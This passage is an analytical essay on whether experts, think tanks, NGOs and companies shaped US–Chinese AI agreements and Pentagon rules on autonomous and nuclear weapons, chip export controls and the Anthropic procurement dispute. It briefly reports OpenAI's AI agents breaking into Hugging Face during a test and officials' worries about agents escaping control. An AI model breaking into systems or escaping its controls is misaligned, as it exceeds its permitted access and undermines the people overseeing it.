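The comparison was useful because the official definitions differ a great deal. The Pentagon defines an autonomous weapon as any weapon that can pick and attack its own targets once activated. In 2018 China told the UN expert group in Geneva that the weapons under discussion had at least five basic features, including that nobody could stop them once they had started. A drone that picks its own targets but obeys a recall order is therefore an autonomous weapon by the American definition but not by the Chinese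 one. Officials from the two countries could agree to restrict autonomous weapons and have different machines in mind.

Other groups held similar talks. One series included a meeting in Thailand in May 2024, the same month as the first official US–Chinese talks on AI. The table lists the main unofficial and official events side by side.

| Date | Unofficial | Official |
|---|---|---|
| October 2019 | Brookings–Tsinghua talks begin | |
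| October 2022 | | US nuclear policy review promises to keep a human "in the loop" |
| November 2023 | | Biden and Xi agree to hold talks on AI |
| February 2024 | Ninth Brookings–Tsinghua meeting, in Munich | |
| Spring 2024 | Brookings publishes the experts' shared view on nuclear use | |
| May 2024 | Another series meets in Thailand | First official AI talks, in Geneva |
| Mid-2024 | Brookings and Tsinghua teams publish their glossary | |
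| November 2024 | | Biden and Xi affirm human control of nuclear use |
| May 2026 | | Trump and Xi agree to start a new AI dialogue |
| September 2026 | Melanie Sisson and Tianjiao Jiang publish proposals | Governments announce the dialogue and an incident channel |
| November 2026 | | Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen |

### Who thought of human control first?

The Brookings article appeared a few weeks before the Geneva talks, so Chinese experts publicly accepted human control of nuclear use about six months before their government did. On the Chinese side, the idea appeared first in the unofficial talks.

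The same is not true of the United States. In its October 2022 review of nuclear policy, the American government promised to keep a human involved in all actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decisions on nuclear use. Two months earlier, the United States, Britain and France had made a similar promise to the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty and described the policy as long-standing. The expert talks were already under way by then, but American officials hardly needed them to conclude that the president should stay in charge. The American and Chinese governments also seem to have considered a joint pledge before Brookings published anything. Press reports ahead of the November 2023 summit said that Biden and Xi were likely to make one, but they agreed only to hold talks.

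The Chinese experts' agreement is hard to interpret. Scholars at a state university would have taken a risk by endorsing a principle that Beijing rejected, so Beijing probably either approved of it already or did not mind. In that case the talks revealed Chinese policy more than they changed it. That information could still have helped Washington, since an American official deciding whether to spend a year pressing for the statement would have wanted to know that China did not object in principle.

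### How the idea could have reached the presidents

The participants had access to officials, but ideas could have passed in either direction. Colin Kahl ran the Pentagon office that oversaw the 2022 review, holding that post from 2021 to 2023. When he later led the American team, he could have taken the review's promise about human involvement to the Chinese experts at least as easily as he could have taken their position to the government. No known memo or briefing shows the principle passing from the meetings to Biden's staff or to Xi's.

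The organisers were also more modest before the statement than after it. In a spring 2024 article about what governments should discuss next, they described their aim as helping the two governments gain confidence in dealing directly with each other. They suggested that the official talks cover human oversight of AI-enabled weapons, AI-enabled attacks on hospitals, dams and electrical grids, and the spread of deepfake videos. They did not suggest a joint declaration on nuclear weapons. They may have asked for one in private, but the article would have been an obvious place to propose it.

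Andrew Forrest's claim that the progress came from the glossary is even weaker. None of the six terms discussed in Munich concerned nuclear weapons, and the closest was human-machine interaction. The presidents' sentence was also short and used ordinary words. A glossary would probably help more with an agreement on conventional weapons, where officials would have to specify which machines they meant.

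### Did each country already agree?

The most direct challenge to the experts' claim appeared on Brookings' own website. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) argues that each country had its own reasons to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons and did not make its restraint conditional on the other's. According to the paper, the governments negotiated "the timing and context of the announcement, not the adherence to the policy".

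They offer this as an interpretation, without supporting documents or testimony from negotiators. It is compatible with Jake Sullivan's account of more than a year of negotiation, because Beijing could have already accepted the principle and still disliked announcing it together with Washington. A joint announcement would look like following an American lead, and Russia had opposed similar language. American officials were also pressing in public. In May 2024 a State Department official urged China and Russia to match the promise that the United States, Britain and France had made.

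If MacCarthy and Schonander are right, outsiders could have affected only when and how China said something it already believed. That would be a change in official wording, and there is no public evidence that either country altered its launch procedures because of the statement. The experts may well have made the wording easier to get by showing American officials that respected Chinese counterparts accepted it. Ordinary diplomacy explains the rest of the outcome, and perhaps all of it. Biden's White House records become open to public requests in January 2030, although classified ones may stay closed for much longer. Kahl's claim would be considerably stronger if a note from 2023 or 2024 showed an official citing the expert meetings as a reason to press Beijing.

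### How official talks resumed

The official talks in Geneva in May 2024 went badly. The United States sent technical experts, led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while China sent political and foreign-policy officials. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, the conversation drifted into politics and trade. The two governments did not hold another official session on AI for more than two years.

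Unofficial contact continued in the meantime, including after Trump's return to office, which is the kind of continuity that organisers of track-two talks promise. In June 2026, R. David Edelman, who had taken part in one of the dialogues for seven years, gave an interview for Brookings at a UN conference in Geneva. He discussed the prospects for new government talks and both countries' worries about AI-enabled cyber and biological threats.

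But it probably did not bring the officials back. MacCarthy and Schonander trace the turning point to 7 April 2026, when the American company Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos, had found previously unknown software flaws and that it would not release the model to the public. Anthropic shared the model with selected organisations, none of them Chinese, so that they could protect their systems. It turned down a Chinese think tank's request for access.

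Trump and Xi met in Beijing five weeks later. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices to keep such models away from "nonstate actors". On 19 May, the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed that the two governments would hold a dialogue.

Bessent then negotiated the details with He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, at trade talks in September. *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*, a report in the Hong Kong newspaper 信報財經新聞, quotes Bessent as saying they had agreed on a formal dialogue and an emergency line for AI safety incidents. Bessent wanted the two sides to reach a common view of the main risks, including AI agents that escape control and non-state groups that use AI for cyberattacks. China's commerce ministry counted this meeting as the first session of the dialogue and placed it under the existing trade consultations, according to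 Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

The governments announced the results at the end of Xi's state visit to Washington (23–25 September). ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official texts, which are almost identical except for the name of the technology. The White House text refers to a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI, and to a channel for "SI incidents", while the Chinese text refers to AI in both places. Yet *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House had said both sides agreed to use the new term. The mismatch does no practical harm, since both governments evidently meant the same thing, but it is a poor start for officials who will need to agree on what counts as an incident.

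The dialogue is only partly about military AI. The governments also agreed to speed up separate work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Bessent's earlier public remarks were mainly about hackers and uncontrolled agents, which threaten both countries, and much less about what their armed forces might do to each other.

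### Where the incident channel came from

Outsiders suggested something like the incident channel long before American officials proposed it to China, but this is weak evidence that they influenced the proposal, because a hotline between rivals is a familiar idea. Washington and Moscow set one up in 1963, after the economist Thomas Schelling and the magazine editor Jess Gorkin, among others, had called for one.

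In its spring 2024 article, Brookings asked which channels the governments should use to clarify their intentions when a deepfake from one country spreads in the other. By July 2026 the industry analyst Paul Triolo thought that the new dialogue could create a "crisis management mechanism", with red lines for areas including AI-enabled cyber operations and autonomous military escalation. MacCarthy and Schonander considered that too ambitious for the next phase. They would have settled for regular exchanges, perhaps with a commitment to contact each other between meetings about urgent matters. The proposals by Sisson, a Brookings researcher, and Jiang, a Chinese scholar, came out in September, which left very little time for them to affect an agreement announced the same month.

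It is less clear than it was in 2024 how any of these ideas would have reached the negotiators. The Brookings–Tsinghua teams consist of national-security specialists, and the leading American had served in a Democratic administration. A Republican Treasury secretary and a Chinese official responsible for the economy led the 2026 negotiations. MacCarthy and Schonander had wanted a narrow exchange between technical experts and had criticised the Geneva talks for straying into trade, but the governments started the new dialogue inside the trade talks.

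The two shocks of 2026 are enough to explain the channel without the think tanks' influence. Anthropic's announcement in April raised fears about what hackers could do with the newest models. In July, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. Bessent referred to that break-in when he discussed the September talks, and he could see from it, without reading a research paper, why one government might want to warn another about runaway software.

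Outside experts may still have influenced how officials understood those shocks, but nobody has published the internal papers that would show it. So far, there is less evidence that they contributed to the incident channel than to the 2024 statement. Among private organisations, AI companies, which are not NGOs, did the most to restart official talks, mostly by building systems that alarmed both governments.

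### What happened in Shenzhen

The governments had scheduled the next exchange for November. Shortly before Trump travelled to China, Bessent said that the two governments would use a dialogue in Shenzhen to share methods for testing AI models and create a direct channel for warnings about serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November for about an hour, their third meeting of the year (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026).

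In a television interview the next day, Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He added that the technology "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". If China accepted this, the agreement went well beyond the 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons.

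The official Chinese account is vaguer. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said that the two countries should work together to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". That could include weapons, but the account does not mention them or report any agreement between the presidents on AI. Xi had also urged human control of AI at the White House in September, when Trump was resisting curbs on the technology, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). In 2024, by contrast, both governments published the commitment on nuclear weapons. Until Beijing confirms the Shenzhen agreement, it is safer to treat it as the American account of what was said.

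Neither Xinhua's account nor Bessent's reported remarks mention a session of the AI dialogue or say that the incident channel is working. It is therefore unclear whether officials held the promised exchange separately from the presidents' meeting. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

Bessent's wording also leaves unclear how much the United States thinks it promised. Requiring humans to take part in every military decision would bar an autonomous drone from choosing its own target, but a rule covering only "major" actions would allow this if a person had ordered the operation. The narrower reading fits American policy better. On the day of the interview, American diplomats were in Geneva at the UN conference on autonomous weapons, where their government opposed binding rules. According to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*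 (Udinmwen, 2026), neither side has explained how the pledge would work.

The Brookings and Tsinghua experts had agreed by 2024 that humans should oversee AI-enabled weapons, so they might claim some credit for Shenzhen too. They would first need to show that China agreed to something there, and then separate the effect of their work from that of the debate on human control of weapons that governments had been holding in Geneva since 2014.

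### What the promises leave open

Neither the 2024 statement nor the Shenzhen pledge provides a way to check compliance or sets a penalty for breaking it. As with autonomous weapons, the evidence of compliance would be in secret software, which a government could change after inspectors left. Either country could also abandon its policy without telling the other.

The governments have not defined human control either. The 2024 statement covers the "decision to use nuclear weapons", whereas the American policy of 2022 also covers the actions that inform the decision and carry it out. The difference could matter if an AI system wrongly concluded from radar data that an attack was under way, and the president had six minutes to approve the response it recommended. A human would still make the decision, as the statement requires, but would have little chance to discover the error. A stricter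 agreement would have to cover the warning the president receives and the time available to question it.

A more basic doubt about the incident channel is whether anyone in Beijing would answer. In February 2023 China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. Six months earlier, Beijing had cancelled several military contacts because the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan. Chinese leaders have used silence to show anger, and officials below them may be reluctant to answer without instructions.

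They might behave differently over an AI accident. If an American company lost control of software that was spreading through Chinese networks, Beijing would want the information, and refusing the call would mainly hurt China. Making the call could be harder, because a government that reports an accident reveals what its companies or armed forces have built and admits that they lost control of it. Berkowitz points out that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. Either government could therefore keep an embarrassing failure secret without breaking any known agreement.

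## Outside advice and advocacy on the Pentagon's use of AI

The public record of what Trump and Xi said about AI in Shenzhen consists of a few sentences from each side. American decisions on military AI are much better documented. The records include successive versions of the same directive or bill, which researchers can compare with what outsiders had asked for. Sometimes this shows that an outsider who appears to have caused a decision could not have done so.

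### Two days in November 2012

On 19 November 2012 Human Rights Watch called on governments to ban fully autonomous weapons before anyone built them. It made the case in a 50-page report, *Losing Humanity*, according to a release published by Common Dreams, *Ban 'Killer Robots' Before It's Too Late* (2012). On 21 November the Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, the first public policy on such weapons by any country. The dates alone do not show that the report led to the policy.

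Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) could not have prompted the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, which was signed two days after the report was published. A Pentagon directive has to pass through many offices before the deputy secretary signs it, and nobody could have drafted and cleared this one in that time. The deputy secretary was Ashton Carter, whose Harvard study had helped persuade the Senate to pay for securing Soviet weapons. Human Rights Watch's *US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems is First in the World* (2013) mentions the two-day gap but does not attribute the directive to the report.

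The directive's content also differed from what the campaigners wanted, since it did not ban autonomous weapons. Its stated purpose, in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), was to reduce failures that could lead to "unintended engagements", a military engineer's concern. It required designs that let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase that Wittes (2012) quoted a few days later in *Pentagon Directive on "Autonomy in Weapon Systems"*. It also required three senior officials to approve most new lethal autonomous systems, once before development and again before use. Gubrud (2012) wrote in *DoD Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* that it looked at first glance like "a stony rejection" of a ban. He was writing for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics who had been raising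 the issue since 2009. Their earlier work could have reached the drafters, but the two-day gap is not evidence either way.

The Pentagon can also influence outside organisations. Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon group that drafted the directive, later moved to the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, and wrote extensively about autonomous weapons. A researcher who noticed that his later publications matched Pentagon policy might wrongly conclude that the think tank had shaped the policy.

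### What changed after 2012

The Pentagon reissued the directive in January 2023. It had an administrative reason to do so, because the 2012 version had a ten-year expiry date. The new version added a working group to advise on reviews and a requirement to follow the department's AI principles. Human Rights Watch (2023) found that the new version kept the old definition of an autonomous weapon and still did not apply to the CIA. It also asked the Pentagon to make its reviews transparent and to limit the use of waivers, which let the deputy secretary skip a review in cases of urgent military need.

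In the defence authorisation act for 2025, one of the annual laws that set military policy, Congress required reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The next year's act added a provision on legal reviews and the notification of waivers, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1061*, an entry in a database of AI laws. This resembles what Human Rights Watch had requested almost three years before. But Congress requested the information for itself, not for the public, and legislators often want to know about waivers even when no NGO has complained.

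On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive again so that AI respects the chain of command, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump says humans control the bomb. The code doesn't know that yet* (2026). Seven weeks later, Tan (2026) argued for updating the directive's definitions in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. Because the revision had already been ordered, the article could have affected the wording but not the decision to revise.

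### The Defense Innovation Board's principles

The Pentagon's AI principles have a much clearer outside source. In 2018 the department asked the Defense Innovation Board, an official advisory committee of people from business and universities, to propose some. The board, chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, held public sessions, took outside comments and voted on its text on 31 October 2019. On 24 February 2020 Defense Secretary Mark Esper adopted all five of its headings, under which military AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable.

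The Pentagon loosened the board's text in several places. The board wanted people to remain responsible for the "outcomes" of AI systems as well as their development and use, but the Pentagon left out "outcomes". The board wanted the Pentagon to "avoid" unintended bias, while Esper's version promised to "minimize" it. The board mentioned shutting down systems that showed unintended "escalatory" behaviour, while the final text covers unintended behaviour in general.

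This is good evidence that outsiders influenced official wording, since most of the board's language survived and the edits are visible. It is weaker evidence that they changed a decision, because the Pentagon had asked for principles and would probably have adopted some without this board. The Pentagon also needed to reassure technology workers, since Google's staff had protested against a military contract months before the request. And a commander can comply with a principle such as "appropriate" judgement in many ways.

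The principles outlasted the board's members, whom Hegseth dismissed in 2025. Congress is now considering a legal basis for a newer Science, Technology, and Innovation Board, according to a Senate Armed Services Committee summary.

### A ban on AI nuclear launch

In April 2023 Senator Ed Markey and three members of the House introduced a bill to forbid spending on any autonomous weapons system that could launch a nuclear weapon without "meaningful human control". The findings in the U.S. Senate's *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act of 2023* (2023) suggest where its sponsors looked for support. One quotes Human Rights Watch and a Harvard law clinic on robots' lack of compassion, a point about autonomous weapons in general. Most of the others cite official documents, including the 2022 nuclear policy review.

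One finding quotes the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a temporary body that Congress created and Schmidt chaired. It had recommended in 2021 that the United States affirm "existing U.S. policy" on human authority over nuclear use and seek similar commitments from Russia and China. The sponsors were therefore asking Congress to make law of something the government already said it did. (The recommendation also predates the Biden–Xi statement by more than three years, which gives the Brookings team another competitor for credit.)

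The Council for a Livable World's *A Timely and Appropriate Response to Modern Nuclear Weapons Concerns* (2023) endorsed the bill a few days after its introduction. Fox News reported that Markey tried to attach a ban to the annual defence act that summer. The bill itself never passed.

| Date | Text | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Markey's bill | Bar spending on launch, or on selecting targets for launch, without meaningful human control |
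| July 2024 | Markey's amendment | Declare a policy of keeping a human "in the loop" for informing and executing the president's decisions |
| December 2024 | Section 1638, enacted | Declare that AI should not compromise human action in executing those decisions |
| June 2026 | Senate committee draft | Prohibit AI from deciding to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon |

Like the 2022 review, the amendment in the Congressional Record (2024) covered the actions that inform the president's decisions, so it was broader than the law that followed. The enacted text, in AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, protects the validation of orders, the functioning of weapons and the principle of "requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President". It does not require a human to check a warning of attack, and it presents AI's potential to strengthen early-warning networks as a benefit.

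Encode, an AI advocacy group, says in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* that it "helped develop key aspects of the provision". It says it worked with the staff of both armed services committees and led a coalition that included former defence officials. This claim is more specific than most because Encode names a section and the offices involved, and committee staff could confirm or deny it. But Encode does not say which words it contributed. Another group, the Center for AI Policy, says in *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment* that the act directs that nuclear weapons stay under "meaningful human control". That phrase is from Markey's failed bill and does not appear in section 1638.

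The rival explanation is that Congress repeated executive policy without anyone having to give anything up. Nextgov's *FY2025 NDAA angles to enhance DOD's AI and quantum sciences capabilities* (2024) linked the provision to the position that Biden and China had taken. Encode may well have helped get the subject into a crowded bill, but the result was a statement of policy that did not require the Pentagon to change anything.

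The 2026 draft, which the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on 10 June, goes further. Two days before the committee finished, two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, introduced a bill with much the same text. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the Republican majority accepted it into the base text. Besides the launch ban, the draft would write the Pentagon's review of autonomous weapons into law and specify what human judgement requires, such as a way for operators to stop the weapon and records of how it chose its targets. The draft leaves out a ban on using AI for nuclear targeting, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed eight days earlier.

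Legislators also have competing claims to credit. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'*, attribute a provision on human authority to Senator Mark Kelly. The Arms Control Association says the committee used substantial parts of his bill but mostly followed Reed and Coons. In October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged Congress to include "robust guardrails" in the final act. The think tank did not originate these guardrails, but it could have helped to keep them in if the final act includes them. Congress had not passed the act as of 8 December, the date on the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026).

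### The chip controls of October 2022

The Commerce Department, not the Pentagon, made the decision that most affected another country's military AI. On 7 October 2022, it restricted exports to China of the most powerful AI chips and the equipment for making advanced chips. It also barred Americans from helping certain Chinese factories without a licence.

Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) had been working on export controls for chips and chipmaking equipment since 2019. Saif Khan and his colleagues mapped the chip supply chain and showed that a few American, Dutch and Japanese companies made chipmaking machines that China could not replace. They recommended tight controls on those machines, but for chips they mostly favoured limits on particular users and uses, such as the Chinese armed forces. In 2021, the national commission on AI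 recommended controls on chipmaking equipment.

Several people from CSET went into government before the rule appeared. Jason Matheny, its founding director, took a senior White House post on technology and national security in 2021, and Khan joined the National Security Council staff. Researchers who use process tracing look for this kind of route to influence.

However, officials were already moving in this direction before CSET published its main work on the subject. The first Trump administration restricted sales to the Chinese company Huawei in 2019 and pressed the Dutch government to stop exports of the most advanced chipmaking machines to China. The 2022 rule also went beyond CSET's advice on chips, because it covered the whole of China instead of selected users. The think tank probably contributed more to the choice of machines and technical limits than to the decision to hold China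 back. Its former staff may have contributed to both, but they would have done so as officials.

The policy has been less stable than this support suggests. In December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell approved Chinese customers its H200 chip, which the controls had kept out of China. Nvidia had argued for years that the restrictions cost it sales and encouraged Chinese rivals.

### Who pays for AI policy advice

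CSET began in 2019 with a $55 million grant from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Most of the funder's money comes from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It has long regarded advanced AI as a possible catastrophic risk, and it has also funded many smaller groups and AI research at RAND.

Such money reaches government mainly through the research centres and fellowships that foundations fund. The centres' staff publish, brief officials and sometimes take government jobs. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, which Open Philanthropy helped to fund, selects fellows with technical knowledge and places them in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Congressional offices can host fellows on outside stipends, and agencies can borrow staff from universities and some non-profits under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, so an office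 with no budget for an AI specialist can get one free.

Politico described this network in October 2023 and reported that Horizon fellows were working for senators and committees involved in AI legislation. The critics it quoted thought the funders were steering Congress towards speculative catastrophes and away from present harms such as discrimination. They also feared that licensing rules for advanced AI would protect the leading companies from competitors. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. A voter reading a bill could not know that someone with a stipend from this network had worked on it.

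Horizon replied that Open Philanthropy had no say in choosing or placing fellows, and that the fellows work on whatever their host offices need. Open Philanthropy publishes its grants, so its support for Horizon was public. Scientific societies have sent fellows to Congress on similar terms since the 1970s. Without such fellows, legislators who know little about AI would depend more on company lobbyists.

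These replies answer the charge of direct control better than the charge of selection. A funder doesn't need to instruct fellows if the programme attracts people who already share its concerns. But a placement shows only that a fellow had access. To show influence, critics would need something like a draft containing a fellow's changes, or evidence that offices with fellows went on to sponsor different bills from similar offices without them. CSET's record is also some evidence against a hidden agenda about catastrophe, since much of its best-known work concerned competition with China. Host offices could easily meet part of the objection by stating fellows' funding on their websites.

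### Companies that can refuse

A company that makes part of a weapon can refuse to supply it, whereas a think tank can only voice its disapproval. In 2018, Google employees tried to get their company to stop helping with Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to pick out objects in drone video. More than 3,000 of them signed a letter saying that Google "should not be in the business of war", and some resigned. In June, Google told staff that it would not renew the contract. It then published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violated international norms.

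The protest clearly changed Google's decision. Academics and campaigners wrote in support, but managers had to worry mainly about losing engineers who could easily find jobs elsewhere. The protest did not stop Maven, which the Pentagon expanded with other suppliers, including Palantir. Google removed the pledge on weapons and surveillance in February 2025, citing global competition in AI among its reasons. That December the Pentagon put Google's Gemini model on a new AI service for its staff.

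In early 2026 Anthropic's management, rather than its staff, refused the Pentagon's terms. Hegseth wanted AI contracts to allow any lawful use, and the Pentagon wanted Anthropic's Claude models for autonomous weapons and surveillance, according to TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless'*. The company would not allow the models to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In February the administration told federal agencies to stop using Claude, and Hegseth labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. This label more often goes to companies suspected of ties to adversarial governments (Croxton, 2026, *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*).

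Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two procurement laws. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California found that the measures before her were "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). According to *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), the Pentagon could stop buying Claude, but it could not punish Anthropic by forbidding military contractors to do unrelated business with the company. On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the supply chain risk label, with one judge dissenting and the majority finding "ample support" for it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (Defense News, 2026) described the ruling as a victory for Trump and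 the Pentagon.

Anthropic could withhold a product the Pentagon was already using on classified networks, which no NGO can do. But the Pentagon had other suppliers, and OpenAI reached an agreement within a day of the February order. OpenAI accepted all lawful uses but said its contract contained similar limits. A supplier's refusal therefore restrains the military only if its product is hard to replace or its competitors refuse too. A company also has much more to lose than a think tank, since the government can cut off its revenue.

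The dispute may have influenced policy indirectly. It made military AI a prominent political issue a few months before senators introduced their bills, several of which addressed domestic surveillance as well as weapons. The timing only suggests a link, but this evidence is at least as strong as the evidence that any NGO influenced the 2026 draft.

### Advice to strengthen and advice to restrain

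The five cases fit fairly well with the expectation that officials will accept advice that makes their country stronger more readily than advice that limits what it can do.

| Decision | Main aim of the outside advice | Result | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous-weapons directive | Restrain | No ban; later reporting to Congress | Internal drafting; expiry date |
| AI principles | Mild restraint | Adopted in four months, slightly weaker | The Pentagon had asked for them |
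| Nuclear launch | Restrain | Policy statement after 20 months; ban pending | Already executive policy |
| Chip controls | Strengthen against China | Adopted, partly beyond the advice | Earlier controls on Huawei |
| Project Maven | Restrain | Google left; the programme grew | Replaceable supplier |

Five cases chosen because they are well known cannot establish a general rule. The comparison also cannot separate the effect of the kind of advice from the effect of the kind of adviser. CSET had money, technical staff and former colleagues in the White House, while the campaigners against autonomous weapons had little of this. CSET's connections might not have helped if it had recommended a ban on autonomous weapons, but it did not recommend one, so these cases cannot test that possibility.

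Some advice to strengthen the country has failed. The AI commission that wanted controls on chipmaking equipment also proposed a national academy to train digital experts for government, but Congress never created it. Advice to restrain the military can succeed when officials already accept the limit, as with nuclear launch, or when it is paired with something they want. The committee's 2026 draft combines its rules on human judgement with a call for the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and AI. Senators similarly paired New START with money for the warhead laboratories.

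It may matter more who loses from a policy. Chip controls hurt Nvidia and its suppliers but did not require the Pentagon to give up anything, whereas a ban on autonomous weapons would take away something the armed forces want. This also helps explain the details of the nuclear texts. Keeping a human in charge of the launch order restricts the military very little, while limits on AI in warning and targeting would affect systems it may want to build. Congress left warning out of the 2024 law, and the Senate committee left targeting out of its 2026 draft.

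Thorough testing is a useful check on this explanation because it makes weapons more reliable but takes Pentagon time and money. The committee's draft would have the department's independent testing office confirm that autonomous weapons work against a realistic enemy. According to the Arms Control Association, the Pentagon's budget request for the same year would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.
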